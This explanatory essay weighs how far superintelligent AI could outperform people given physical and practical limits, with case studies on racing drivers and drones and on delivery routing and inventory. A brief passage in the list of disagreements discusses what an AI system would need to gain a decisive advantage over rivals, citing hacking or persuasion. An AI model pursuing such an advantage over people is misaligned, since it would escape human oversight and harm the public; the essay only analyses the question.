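Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, in which case better AI would make existing machines much more useful. She also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots, with superintelligent systems directing laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but thinks it could take decades. His example of delivery robots is only weak evidence against Cotra because nobody was using a superintelligence to improve them, although making a motor last longer normally involves running motors until they fail.

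### Limits that delay and then yield

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the best-known account of limits that hold at first and then loosen. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Yudkowsky and Soares think 10,000 times human speed is possible on existing chips. Amodei calls his imagined AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in five to ten years.

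Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. His starting point is complements. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. In the same way, he says, people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He names five factors that limit intelligence or complement it, and thinks that most of them would loosen with time:

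| Factor | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | A bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | Better measuring tools in biology, but nothing for chaos in general |
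| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments slow down useful inventions | A better system of clinical trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing outruns light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum of energy | Nothing |

Amodei argues that intelligence would be "heavily bottlenecked" by other factors at first but would increasingly find ways around them. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

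The long run can last more than a decade. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider, its current particle accelerator, in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008. Better planning could surely have saved some of those 14 years, but the project also involved making and installing more than a thousand superconducting magnets in a 27 km tunnel. Human constraints, unlike physical ones, bind only a system that complies with them, and Amodei assumes that the AI he describes does.

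### Why biology might go ten times faster

Amodei, a former biologist, applies this framework to biology. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are general tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire. If AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, most other advances would follow, and 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into five to ten.

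He gives several reasons for thinking that these discoveries depend on intelligence:

- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. He says that people had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for editing genes.
- Many came from small, scrappy projects, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.
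- Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

The argument is good because it looks at where progress has come from, but its evidence is less clear than it seems. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they belonged to an immune system until 2007, and the paper that turned that system into a programmable cutting tool came out in 2012. For much of those 25 years, then, people didn't know what the sequences did. Smarter researchers would still have had to run the decisive experiments, though they might have run them sooner.

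The other reasons have gaps too. The same people may succeed repeatedly because an early success brings them money and good students. Looking only at small projects that worked also leaves out the ones that failed, and if thousands failed, luck played a larger part.

Amodei's tenfold figure refers to discoveries per year, which can increase even if each discovery takes as long as before, provided enough projects run in parallel. But ten times as many projects of the same kind would need roughly ten times as many benches, microscopes and mice, unless AI were much better at choosing which experiments to run. Amodei expects that it would be. He describes a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents new methods, and he rejects the common picture of AI as a tool for analysing data.

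Clinical trials are a bottleneck that looks physical but that better thinking could shrink. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a huge study can distinguish that from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. According to Amodei, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Ageing is harder because its effects take decades to appear, and he thinks researchers would first need reliable early markers of it.

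Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The second rate is at least as fast, but he argues that experiments and new hardware involve a fixed delay. If a chain of experiments must take four years, it produces nothing in the first year, but an enormous amount of parallel work could finish in the fifth. The weakness in this argument is that 1,000 years of progress would presumably require much longer chains than 100 years, so the delay would grow too.

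He also thinks that AI will probably help build even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other factors would limit the results. This is where he and Cotra differ most. If a country of geniuses can find ways around bottlenecks, a much smarter successor should find more, and the essay gives little reason for the gains to stop near ten.

Amodei's later essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition of powerful AI from his 2024 essay, so both are about the same imagined system.

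### Is there always a way round?

The claim that someone will find a way round a limit is hard to test. If nobody has found one yet, a believer can say that the AI wasn't smart enough or that it needed more time. The opposite claim, that some bottleneck will always turn up, is no easier to refute.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that each side already has an explanation for why the other is wrong. Sceptics say people have always expected the latest technology to transform growth and have always been disappointed. Those who expect rapid change say sceptics simply assume there will be bottlenecks, and that each specific bottleneck, when examined, only somewhat lowers a very high peak. She thinks this helps explain why long discussions have changed few minds.

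In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the spread of AI *within the AI industry* by more than a couple of years once the raw capabilities exist. The industry faces little regulation and likes new technology, and AI companies can take over the work of slow suppliers. Her claim is easier to test because it names particular bottlenecks and a period. People could watch how long chip factories and power companies take to adopt AI systems that already work.

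*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* includes Cotra's discussion of Narayanan's idea that systems such as self-driving cars have to learn from failures in real conditions, which takes time, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. Simulation is the obvious way around this, and developers can measure how many real failures their simulators would have predicted.

Amodei's forecast can be tested because it includes a number and a deadline. But the deadline is counted from the arrival of powerful AI, and people may disagree about when that was. AI now proves famous theorems, which meets part of his definition, but the definition also requires systems to be better than the most capable humans at directing experiments.

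### Where the three views part

The people who expect early limits, distant limits or limits that give way disagree about five factual questions:

1. How much headroom is there with the means people already have? Narayanan and Kapoor think there is little in most real-world tasks, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a great deal. Comparing human records with a computed optimum can settle this for some tasks, such as driving a racing car round a track or planning delivery routes.
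2. How many experiments can reasoning, simulation or better instruments replace? Amodei thinks enough to speed up biology tenfold but not to remove the delay. Yudkowsky has argued that a strong reasoner would need far less data than people do.
3. How much of what people fail to predict is unpredictable for anyone? Amodei agrees with the sceptics about chaotic systems. For elections, wars and markets, the answer has to come from forecasting records.
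4. How fast can physical inputs grow once machines help to build machines? Cotra's forecast needs this to take a year or two. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.
5. What does it take to gain a decisive advantage over rivals? Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough, and mention the Spanish conquistadors. The conquistadors also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies on their side. If a lead in hacking or persuasion were enough, ceilings in most other activities would offer little protection, but if an AI system also needed factories and armies, they could matter a lot.

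## Racing: how close the best drivers and pilots are to the physical optimum

Racing is a good domain for measuring how much better people could do with the means they already have. Motor sport has selected and trained drivers for more than a century, most professionals start in karts as children, and timing equipment records results to a thousandth of a second. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about skilled people, champions should be very close to the physical limit. Long effort by talented people doesn't guarantee this, as the example of mathematics shows, but in racing it can be tested, because engineers can estimate the limit from physics and machines have now raced the champions.

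### Why a lap has a minimum time

A car going round a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. On a flat road the tyres can supply at most μ*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the tyres grip. Setting the two equal gives the highest possible speed:

*v* = √(μ*gr*)

With a tire friction coefficient μ of 1.5 and a radius of 100 metres, the maximum speed in a flat corner, √(μgr), is about 38 metres per second, or 138 km/h. A driver who tries to go faster slides wide. Wings that press a car onto the road raise the limit, but this formula leaves them out. The value of μ is realistic, since *AMZ Driverless* (2019) describes a driverless student race car that reached 1.5 *g* in corners, "close to the tire limit".

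Cornering speed is proportional to the square root of grip, so a driver who uses 98% of the available grip corners only about 1% slower than one who uses all of it. If corners take up half of an 80-second lap, that driver loses about 0.4 seconds in them, plus a little on the straights that follow. That is a lot in a close race, but no amount of intelligence could gain much more than that from the same tyres.

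The fastest lap depends on more than cornering speed, because tyres share their grip between turning and braking, and a wider line through a bend allows more speed but covers more distance. Engineers find the best combination using minimum-time optimal control. They divide the lap into short steps and write a model that predicts the vehicle's next position and speed from its current state and the controls. A computer then searches for the sequence of steering, throttle and braking that gives the shortest total time while keeping the vehicle on the track and within its limits of grip and power. Because the search adjusts the whole sequence together, it can find laps where a slower entry to a bend saves time overall by allowing a faster exit onto a long straight.

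A computed optimum applies to the modelled vehicle, which never exactly matches the real one. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) computed a time-optimal flight for a racing drone and had a controller follow it. The computation took hours. In a simple simulation the drone averaged 4.92 seconds a lap but completed only 44% of its attempts. The real drone crashed immediately after launch. A time-optimal flight uses all the available thrust, so the controller has none left to correct errors.

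Song and colleagues also trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in simulation. It averaged 5.14 seconds in the same simple simulation and never failed. On the real drone it averaged 5.35 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time. Comparing 5.35 with 4.92 suggests that the time could fall by 8%, but about half of that gap comes from the difference between the real drone and the model. Comparing 5.14 with 4.92 is fairer and gives a gap of 4%. Some of that gap may not be recoverable without losing reliability, because the best achievable time is slower when a pilot has to finish the lap than when any risk is acceptable.

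### Racing games

The cleanest contests between people and machines take place in simulators, where everyone drives an identical car. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared a trained network with human players in three combinations of car and track. The percentages show how much slower the humans were:

| Setting | Machine's best lap | Fastest human | Median human |
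|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.91 s | 76.06 s (0.2%) | 82.30 s (8.4%) |
| B | 99.41 s | 99.45 s (0.04%) | 107.26 s (7.9%) |
| C | 126.70 s | 127.32 s (0.5%) | 133.98 s (5.7%) |

A median player of this game could cut several seconds from each lap with more skill, but the fastest human was already nearly as fast as the machine.

Sony AI's GT Sophy, announced in 2022, also raced against other cars. In July 2021 it beat top players in time trials, where each car drives alone, but lost the team races to them by 86 points to 70. After more training it won the October rematch by 104 to 52, so there was evidently more to learn about racing against opponents than about driving alone.

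GT Sophy received exact data on the shape of the road ahead. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, gave a new agent only what a driver might have, a 64-by-64-pixel view from the car and readings such as its speed. The agent beat the fastest of more than 130,000 players in each of three time trials. It did so on every lap it drove at Spa and on 94% of its laps at Monza. Its times were about the same as GT Sophy's. Because the two agents had different information, their similar times are some evidence that little time was left to gain. The evidence is weak, though, because Vasco and colleagues trained both with the same method and rewards, so both might be missing the same improvements.

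Machines don't always outdrive expert humans. In *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024), which used the simulator Assetto Corsa, the best learned driver matched a professional esports driver in a light single-seater, but expert humans consistently beat it in a BMW GT3 car. A machine's lap is therefore a poor substitute for a computed optimum, since it shows only that the optimum is at least that fast.

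### Drones

Professional drone pilots fly through a series of gates while watching video from the drone through goggles. In 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, raced three champions on a 75-metre lap that a professional pilot had designed. The drones had the same weight, shape and motors, and the humans had a week to practise. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races, and that its best race was half a second faster than the best human one. Swift lost two races because it was slower and eight after collisions with a gate or the opponent.

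The next large test was a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, run by the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League. A team from Delft University of Technology won, beating three human world champions in succession. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Delft drone covered two laps in 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, while the fastest human to finish any heat took 19.14 seconds, about 15% longer. But none of the three champions finished the heat against the Delft drone, and in the final the drone didn't finish either. So the results depended on willingness to take risks as well as speed.

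The tournament showed a larger spread among the AI drones, even though the organisers gave every AI team the same kind of drone. With better software, Delft's drone reached about 100 km/h on the track, more than double the 43 km/h reached in the main time trial by the system in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), which won podium places in several events.

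Human pilots differ widely too. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) tested a drone built by Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) against three professionals flying replicas weighted with lead to match it. On the first track, the world champion Minchan Kim averaged 4.71 seconds a lap and TII's drone averaged 4.65. The other two pilots, both from the top ten of the Drone Champions League, were roughly 40% and 60% slower than Kim. In Formula 1, a driver more than 7% slower than the fastest time in the first part of qualifying normally can't enter the race. Drone racing has been a professional sport only since about 2015, and its best pilots seem to have had too little time to reach similar speeds.

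Kim's best lap took 3.84 seconds and the machine's took 4.40, probably mainly because TII's team had planned the machine's flight as if its motors could lift only 3.8 times its weight, when they could lift about 7 times. With a less cautious plan, the machine tended to fail at a hairpin turn. Even a champion's ordinary laps can leave a lot of room for improvement. Kim's average lap was 23% slower than his best, although one very slow lap and his more cautious flying inflate that figure.

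Kim raced TII's newest drone in Abu Dhabi in January 2026 and won the best-of-nine final 5–4. The drone had just set the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds (DroneLife, *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance*, 2026). According to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), published on TII's own website, Kim often let the machine lead and flew clean laps until it crashed. Unlike the machine, he could continue after a fall. Unfamiliar lighting and disturbed air from a nearby drone also caused the machine trouble. It had more to gain from crashing less than from flying faster, and a minimum lap time doesn't measure that kind of improvement.

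### Full-size cars

*Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on teaching cars to recover from skids, describes reinforcement learning as outperforming expert humans across racing and drifting. That fits the results from games and some from drones, but professional drivers in full-size race cars were still ahead in September 2026.

A2RL held its first race for autonomous cars in 2024, when they were about 10 seconds a lap slower than a professional driver. In November 2025 the winning team's car raced Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver who helps A2RL develop its cars. According to A2RL (2025), the autonomous car started 10 seconds ahead to keep the two cars out of each other's way, and the aim was to compare their fastest laps. Kvyat's fastest lap took 57.57 seconds and the autonomous car's took 59.1, a gap of 2.7% (TUM MIRMI, *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*).

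RACER's *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing* (2025) reports that some autonomous cars had already beaten human benchmark laps in qualifying. Since Kvyat was still clearly faster than the best of them, those benchmarks were probably slower than a top driver could manage. The newest result has the same problem. NTU Singapore (2026) reports that at Imola in Italy, where a lap takes about 97 seconds, the best autonomous lap in testing was within 0.85 seconds of one by the Super Formula driver Juju Noda. Both the track and the human driver had changed, so this gap of under 1% isn't clear evidence of rapid progress.

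Machines may well overtake professionals in these cars soon, but all their improvement so far has been below the human level, so it doesn't show how far above that level the physical limit is. The best evidence from a real car comes from a much smaller one. *A Holistic Motion Planning and Control Solution* (2021) describes a contest on a short course with sharp turns, in which the machine's best lap took 13.39 seconds and a professional's took 13.62. The car was lighter without a driver, which may explain part of the 1.7% difference.

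### How much of the difference is better driving

A machine can win by making better decisions, or by reacting faster, having better sensors or carrying no fragile passenger. Swift took 40 milliseconds to act on what its sensors detected, while expert pilots took 220 on average. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 3.6 metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. Swift also left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average, about a quarter of the half-second by which its fastest race beat the fastest human race.

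Other differences in equipment both helped and hurt Swift. It measured its own acceleration, which pilots on the ground can't feel, but its camera refreshed only a quarter as often as theirs. The drone that Song and colleagues raced against the same three champions had a larger advantage because a motion-capture system gave it its exact position. It flew closer to the edges of the gates, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to this precision.

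Some of Swift's lead does seem to come from better planning. It took tighter turns than the humans, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it optimised over a longer stretch of track, since pilots plan at most about one gate ahead. In one difficult manoeuvre, the humans were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall.

Faster reactions partly count towards the payoff of intelligence, because some of those 220 milliseconds are thinking time and the rest is taken up by eyes, nerves and muscles. The racing games give the most useful estimate of what better decisions alone are worth. In Gran Turismo Sport, the machine beat the fastest human by 0.04% to 0.5%. That lead includes whatever it gained from quick reactions, so its better decisions can't have been worth more than that.

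Tolerance of acceleration is easier to separate out because it doesn't depend on intelligence. The drone that Song and colleagues built reached more than 12 *g*, while fighter pilots in pressure suits can take about 9 *g* for a short time. Cornering speed rises with the square root of acceleration, so going from 9 to 12 *g* allows about 15% more speed through the same turn, whether software or a human with a remote control is flying the drone.

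### From driving to design

A driver near the limit can gain more speed by raising that limit than by driving better. A driver using 98% of the available grip could corner only about 1% faster by driving perfectly, while tyres with 10% more grip would raise cornering speed by about 5%. In Formula 1, teammates in the same model of car often qualify within a few tenths of a second of each other, while the gap between the fastest and slowest cars is usually well over a second.

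Optimal control helps with this kind of design. *Time-optimal Control Strategies for Electric Race Cars with Different Transmission Technologies* (2020) presents a method for computing the fastest lap with each candidate transmission, so engineers can compare the cars without the driver's skill affecting the result. A much more intelligent designer could explore far more options this way, but someone would still have to build the promising ones and find out where the model was wrong.

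Formula 1 deliberately limits testing. Under the 2025 rules, the reigning champion team got 70% of the standard wind-tunnel allowance and the tenth-placed team got 115%. The rules also limited computer simulations of airflow, and all the teams shared a single three-day test before the season. A superintelligent team couldn't buy extra runs, so it would have to get more from each one.

Clever design can still bring large gains. In 2009 Brawn GP, which had taken over Honda's abandoned team, used a loophole in the rules to get more downforce from the rear of its car. It won six of the first seven races and the championship. Two other teams had found the same loophole, rivals copied it within months, and rule-makers closed it for 2011. Presumably, a more intelligent team would find more loopholes and rule-makers would keep closing them.

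Teams can also gain time through race strategy. A car loses roughly 20 seconds by stopping for new tyres on many circuits, and much less while a safety car is slowing the field after an accident. A team that always stopped on the right lap would gain more than it could from a slightly better driver. But the timing of accidents is mostly luck, so even a good strategist can only allow for the chance of a safety car.

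### How far racing represents other activities

Racing is an unusually favourable example for the argument that physical limits soon cap the payoff of greater intelligence. Drivers repeat the same lap hundreds of times, learn within seconds whether a change helped, and can feel the tyres start to slide when they reach the limit. A mathematician gets no such signal that a proof is nearby, and a manager may never find out how well a rejected plan would have worked. People should therefore be closer to the ceiling in racing than in most other work, so a headroom of 1% there can't serve as an estimate for running a company or planning a war.

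The rules also forbid most of the ways intelligence helps elsewhere. A driver may not take a shortcut, a team may not enter a different kind of vehicle, and no racing league would allow anything like the barcodes that guide Gwern's warehouse robot. By contrast, someone who wants to get a parcel across a city can change the route, combine it with other deliveries or send a file instead.

Even so, many jobs include physical tasks that resemble a lap, with fixed equipment and a well-understood goal, such as landing an airliner or operating a crane. The evidence from racing suggests that a superintelligence would do these tasks more consistently than the best people, and perhaps more safely, but only a little faster.

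### The missing measurement

No experiment described here compares champions, machines and the computed optimum in the same vehicle on the same track. Song and colleagues came close, but they compared their machine with the computed optimum on one track and with the champions on another. The literature on cars has a similar gap. *Biasing the Driving Style of an Artificial Race Driver* (2025) reviews models that imitate how professionals drive, which are only indirect evidence about the drivers themselves. One model was 1.7% slower than the computed optimum, and two others were never compared with it.

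A racing simulator would be the easiest place to start, because its software defines the car's physics exactly and researchers could compute the optimum without guessing about tyres or air. Champions and trained agents could drive the same car, with the agents held to human reaction times. A real car would need ballast to replace the driver's weight, as in TII's drone experiment, and a range of computed optima to reflect uncertainty about grip. Researchers should also record how often each driver crashes, because a champion who is 2% off the optimum and always finishes may have little left to learn. If champions and machines were both 5% off at the same level of risk, the close finishes in racing games would have been misleading about how near people are to the limit, and even a century of competition would have left them well short of it.

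## Logistics: how much better planning can still save

Logistics researchers routinely compare plans with a computed optimum, which racing still lacks. For many delivery problems, they can compute the best possible plan or prove that a given plan is within, say, 1% of it. They can then estimate how much a firm would save with perfect planning and the same vans, roads and customers.

### Two routing problems

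In the travelling salesman problem, a round trip through *n* points can start anywhere and run in either direction, so there are (*n* − 1)!/2 different trips. That is 181,440 trips for 10 points and about 1.3 × 10²² for 24. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would take about 400,000 years to check every trip through 24 points.

The vehicle routing problem is closer to what a delivery firm faces. Several vans with limited room leave a depot, and the planner must decide which customers each van serves and in what order. Real firms must also meet other conditions, such as promised delivery times.

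### Proving that a route is nearly the best

A planner can learn how good a route is without finding the best one, by proving that no route could be shorter than some length, called a *lower bound*. If a route is 102 km long and the lower bound is 100 km, the route is at most 2% longer than the shortest possible. That percentage is its *optimality gap*.

Suppose a depot and three customers sit at the corners of a rectangle measuring 3 km by 4 km. Every round trip uses two connections at each corner, one to arrive and one to leave. The two shortest connections at any corner are 3 km and 4 km, since the diagonal is 5 km. Adding 3 + 4 over four corners gives 28 km, but this counts every connection twice, once at each end, so no round trip can be shorter than 14 km. Driving round the edge takes exactly 14 km, so it is the shortest possible route, and we can prove this without checking any other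 route.

With more points, this simple bound usually falls well short. A program called Concorde gets much closer. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. Concorde first solves an easier problem in which a route may use fractions of a connection, such as half of one road and half of another. Every real route also satisfies these looser rules, so the answer can't be longer than the shortest real route. The answer often isn't a real route, and may be several separate loops. Concorde then adds a rule that excludes this answer but no real route, and solves the problem again, which can raise the bound but never lower it. If this still doesn't produce a real route, Concorde picks a connection and splits the problem into two versions, one that must use the connection and one that must not. It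 drops a version once that version's bound exceeds the length of the best route found so far.

The 85,900-point problem is the largest listed as solved this way, and its points come from a chip application at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that the best route was 142,382,641 units long and the lower bound before any splitting was about 142,381,678, a gap of 0.0007%. The full computation took more than 136 years of processor time and proved that no shorter route exists. But an ordinary search program had already found a route of that length, so the proof didn't shorten it.

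The tour of 1.9 million places around the world shows the same pattern. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports that Yuichi Nagata improved the record in October 2025 with a tour 44 metres shorter than the old one, out of about 7.5 million km. No tour can be more than about 3,500 km shorter than the new one. The largest possible saving may be smaller than that, because the limit comes from a 2007 lower bound on the tour's length, and a better bound might be higher.

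### Hard in the worst case, easy on most maps

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case exactly without computing time growing explosively as points are added. Gwern's objection to arguments from hardness applies here, because a few very hard cases are enough to make a problem NP-hard.

Hougardy and Zhong (2018) deliberately built such cases in *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*. They spaced points evenly along the sides of an equilateral triangle and along the lines from its corners to its centre. Concorde needed several days to solve a problem with about 200 of these points, more than a million times as long as for standard test problems of similar size. As the patterns grow, the length of the shortest route approaches 4/3 of the bound given by the relaxed problem, so Concorde has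 to split the problem again and again to close the large gap.

Customers rarely live in patterns like this. *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space of the Computationally Intractable Traveling Salesman Problem* (Acuña and Parada, 2010) summarises research suggesting that very hard cases are rare in practice and that good programs exploit the structure of typical ones. Hougardy and Zhong note that even for hard patterns on a flat map, some methods can get within any chosen margin of the shortest route in polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than the number of routes as stops are added.

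### How close people and programs get

Macgregor and Ormerod found in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem* (1996) that people are good at small route puzzles, with 10 and 20 points. In a much larger experiment, Yan and colleagues collected more than 20 million routes from 1,107 people playing an online game. The average route was 6.2% longer than the shortest possible route with 10 points and 11.0% longer with 24.

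The players had little reason to try harder, because they never learned how long their routes were and the prizes rewarded finishing many puzzles. They spent an average of 3.5 seconds on a 10-point puzzle and 8.7 seconds on a 24-point one. About 140 people tried each puzzle, and the best of their routes averaged only 0.3% longer than the optimal route, even with 24 points. Acuña and Parada let 28 people retry puzzles as often as they liked and told them the length of each attempt. Their routes improved significantly, mostly because they kept the connections that belonged to the optimal route and changed the others, though they got worse at this after many attempts.

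Delivery firms use software to solve much larger problems. *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) compares eight programs on vehicle routing problems. One standard set has 100 problems with roughly 100 to 1,000 customers each. Researchers have proved the optimum for 61 of them, and nobody has improved on the best known solution to any of the other 39 since June 2021. The table compares two of the programs with the human players.

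| Planner | Problem | Time per run | Average excess over the best known route |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One route, 10 points | 3.5 seconds | 6.2% |
| People | One route, 24 points | 8.7 seconds | 11.0% |
| Google's OR-Tools | Many vans, 100–1,000 customers | 10 minutes | 3.95% |
| AILS-II, a research program | Many vans, 100–1,000 customers | 10 minutes | 0.08% |

A firm that plans routes as well as OR-Tools could therefore cut its distance by nearly 4% by switching to an already published program. A superintelligent planner could then save perhaps another 0.1%. Real firms may have more to gain, because these test problems leave out traffic, promised delivery times and customers who change their minds.

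AI has started to design routing programs too. For larger problems, with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, Queiroga and colleagues ran each program for 120 hours of processor time on each problem, then held a 30-day contest in January and February 2026 to beat the results. The winners, from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, had language models rewrite parts of AILS-II and kept the versions that worked best. Another top-three team used a similar method. Contestants improved 99 of the 100 solutions, but by an average of only about 0.09%, or 90 metres on a 100 km route, and by at most 0.419%.

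Some of that gain came from sheer computing power, since the winners used about 117 years of processor time. Nobody has proven an optimum for the large problems, and several leading teams built on AILS-II, so they might all have missed the same improvement. The proofs for the smaller problems make a large oversight unlikely, but mathematicians would need good lower bounds for the large problems to rule one out.

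### What deployed systems saved

The parcel company UPS provides the most detailed account of a deployed system. Its ORION program sets the order in which 55,000 American drivers each make their 140 to 160 daily stops. Holland, Levis and colleagues, all UPS staff, report in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017) that ORION cost $295 million to develop and deploy. They expected full deployment to save 100 million miles and $300–400 million a year.

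The savings come to about 7 miles per driver per working day and, in money, roughly 1% of the revenue of UPS's American parcel business. These figures come from UPS and were checked by a finance unit outside the project. But UPS compared each depot's performance before and after the change, so the savings may come partly from cleaner data and closer supervision.

Many of the savings came from visiting a neighbourhood once instead of twice. Holland and colleagues write that few people at UPS had believed such savings were possible. During a demonstration ride, the vice president in charge of industrial engineering asked whether the company had been rewarding drivers for doing the wrong thing. UPS had employed industrial engineers for decades, so experts had underestimated the room for improvement here too, though by far less than in mathematics.

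The first version of ORION failed because it aimed for the mathematically shortest route. Its routes looked cheaper on a computer, but they changed from day to day and didn't account for how the vans were loaded, so drivers wasted time hunting for parcels. Some shops got their deliveries near the end of the day, when the driver was due to collect from them anyway. The successful version stays fairly close to each area's customary route and discourages left turns and zigzagging across busy streets.

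Missing data was a bigger obstacle than computation. Commercial maps were too inaccurate, so UPS corrected them with GPS records from its own vans. An employee initially needed 17 days to prepare one route, and later six. At six days each, 55,000 routes require about 1,300 years of work, although an AI system could surely do much of the map correction faster. Some drivers still beat ORION, partly because they knew things that were missing from its data.

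ORION also left much of the problem unsolved, because it ordered the stops for each van but kept the existing method of assigning parcels to vans. UPS was working on that next, so its reported savings were less than the total that better planning could achieve.

Amazon has applied AI to the robots that carry shelves and parcels around its warehouses. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots and reports how well they make predictions. When Amazon announced the system in 2025, Amazon itself forecast that the robots' travel would become 10% more efficient. That travel is only part of the time between an order and a delivery.

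### What a plan cannot remove

Suppose a driver works 510 minutes a day and makes 150 stops, each taking two minutes for parking, walking and handing over parcels. The stops take 300 minutes, which leaves 210 for driving. A plan that cut driving by 10% would save 21 minutes, or 4% of the day. To save much more, the firm would have to shorten the stops, for example with lockers or a better van.

A ship sailing from Shanghai to Rotterdam through the Suez Canal covers roughly 10,500 nautical miles, which takes about 27 days at 16 knots. If a port can unload ten ships a day and eleven arrive, the queue grows by one ship a day, regardless of the order in which the port takes them. In January 2022, more than 100 container ships were waiting for the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. A new booking system let ships slow down or wait further out at sea, which was safer and cleaner, but it couldn't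 speed up unloading.

Demand varies too. UPS delivered about 16 million parcels in the United States on a typical day in 2015 and 34 million worldwide on its busiest day. It can forecast the Christmas peak easily enough, but it still needs the vans, aircraft and people to deliver the extra parcels.

For demand that nobody can forecast exactly, firms hold spare goods, called safety stock. A common formula for the amount is

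stock = *z* · σ · √*L*

Here σ is the typical error in forecasting one day's demand, *L* is the number of days a new delivery takes, and *z* sets how rarely the firm is willing to run out. A *z* of 1.65 means that stock lasts until the next delivery about 95% of the time. The square root appears because errors on different days partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the typical error over nine days is only three times the error for one day.

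With *z* = 1.65, σ = 100 units a day and *L* = 9 days, the firm needs 1.65 × 100 × 3 = 495 spare units. A planner could reduce this in two ways:

| Change | Calculation | Safety stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 × 100 × √9 | 495 |
| Forecasts 20% better | 1.65 × 80 × √9 | 396 |
| Delivery in 4 days | 1.65 × 100 × √4 | 330 |
| Both | 1.65 × 80 × √4 | 264 |

To match the faster delivery by forecasting alone, the firm would have to cut its forecast error by a third, which may be impossible if much of the error is irreducible. Faster delivery usually requires planes, closer factories or more frequent sailings, although part of the nine days may be paperwork, which AI could speed up. The formula also assumes that each day's error is independent of the others. If a product becomes fashionable, demand exceeds the forecast day after day and the firm needs far more stock. Noticing the fashion early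 would then be worth more than the table shows.

### Changing the network

All these estimates hold the network fixed, and people who expect more from superintelligence can fairly object to that. A smarter planner might move the warehouses, change the product or make it somewhere else. Each of these would change the limit on savings, so an optimality gap of 0.1% doesn't measure how much they could save.

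History supports the objection. In 1956 it cost nearly $6 a ton to load loose cargo onto a ship. The trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean packed cargo into metal containers that a crane could lift from a truck to a ship, and the cost fell to about 16 cents. No improvement in the order of port calls could have saved nearly as much. But containers required new cranes, ships and docks, and international standards for their sizes came only in the late 1960s. A superintelligence might have thought of the container much earlier, but people would still have had to build the ports and equipment to use it.

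Some redesigns need less construction. A firm with four regional warehouses, each holding the 495 spare units from the example, has 1,980 in total. If demand in the four regions is independent, the regional forecast errors partly cancel, so a single central warehouse faces a typical daily error of only 200 units and needs just 990 spare units. Centralizing halves the firm's safety stock without better forecasts, but the firm has to drive further to its customers.

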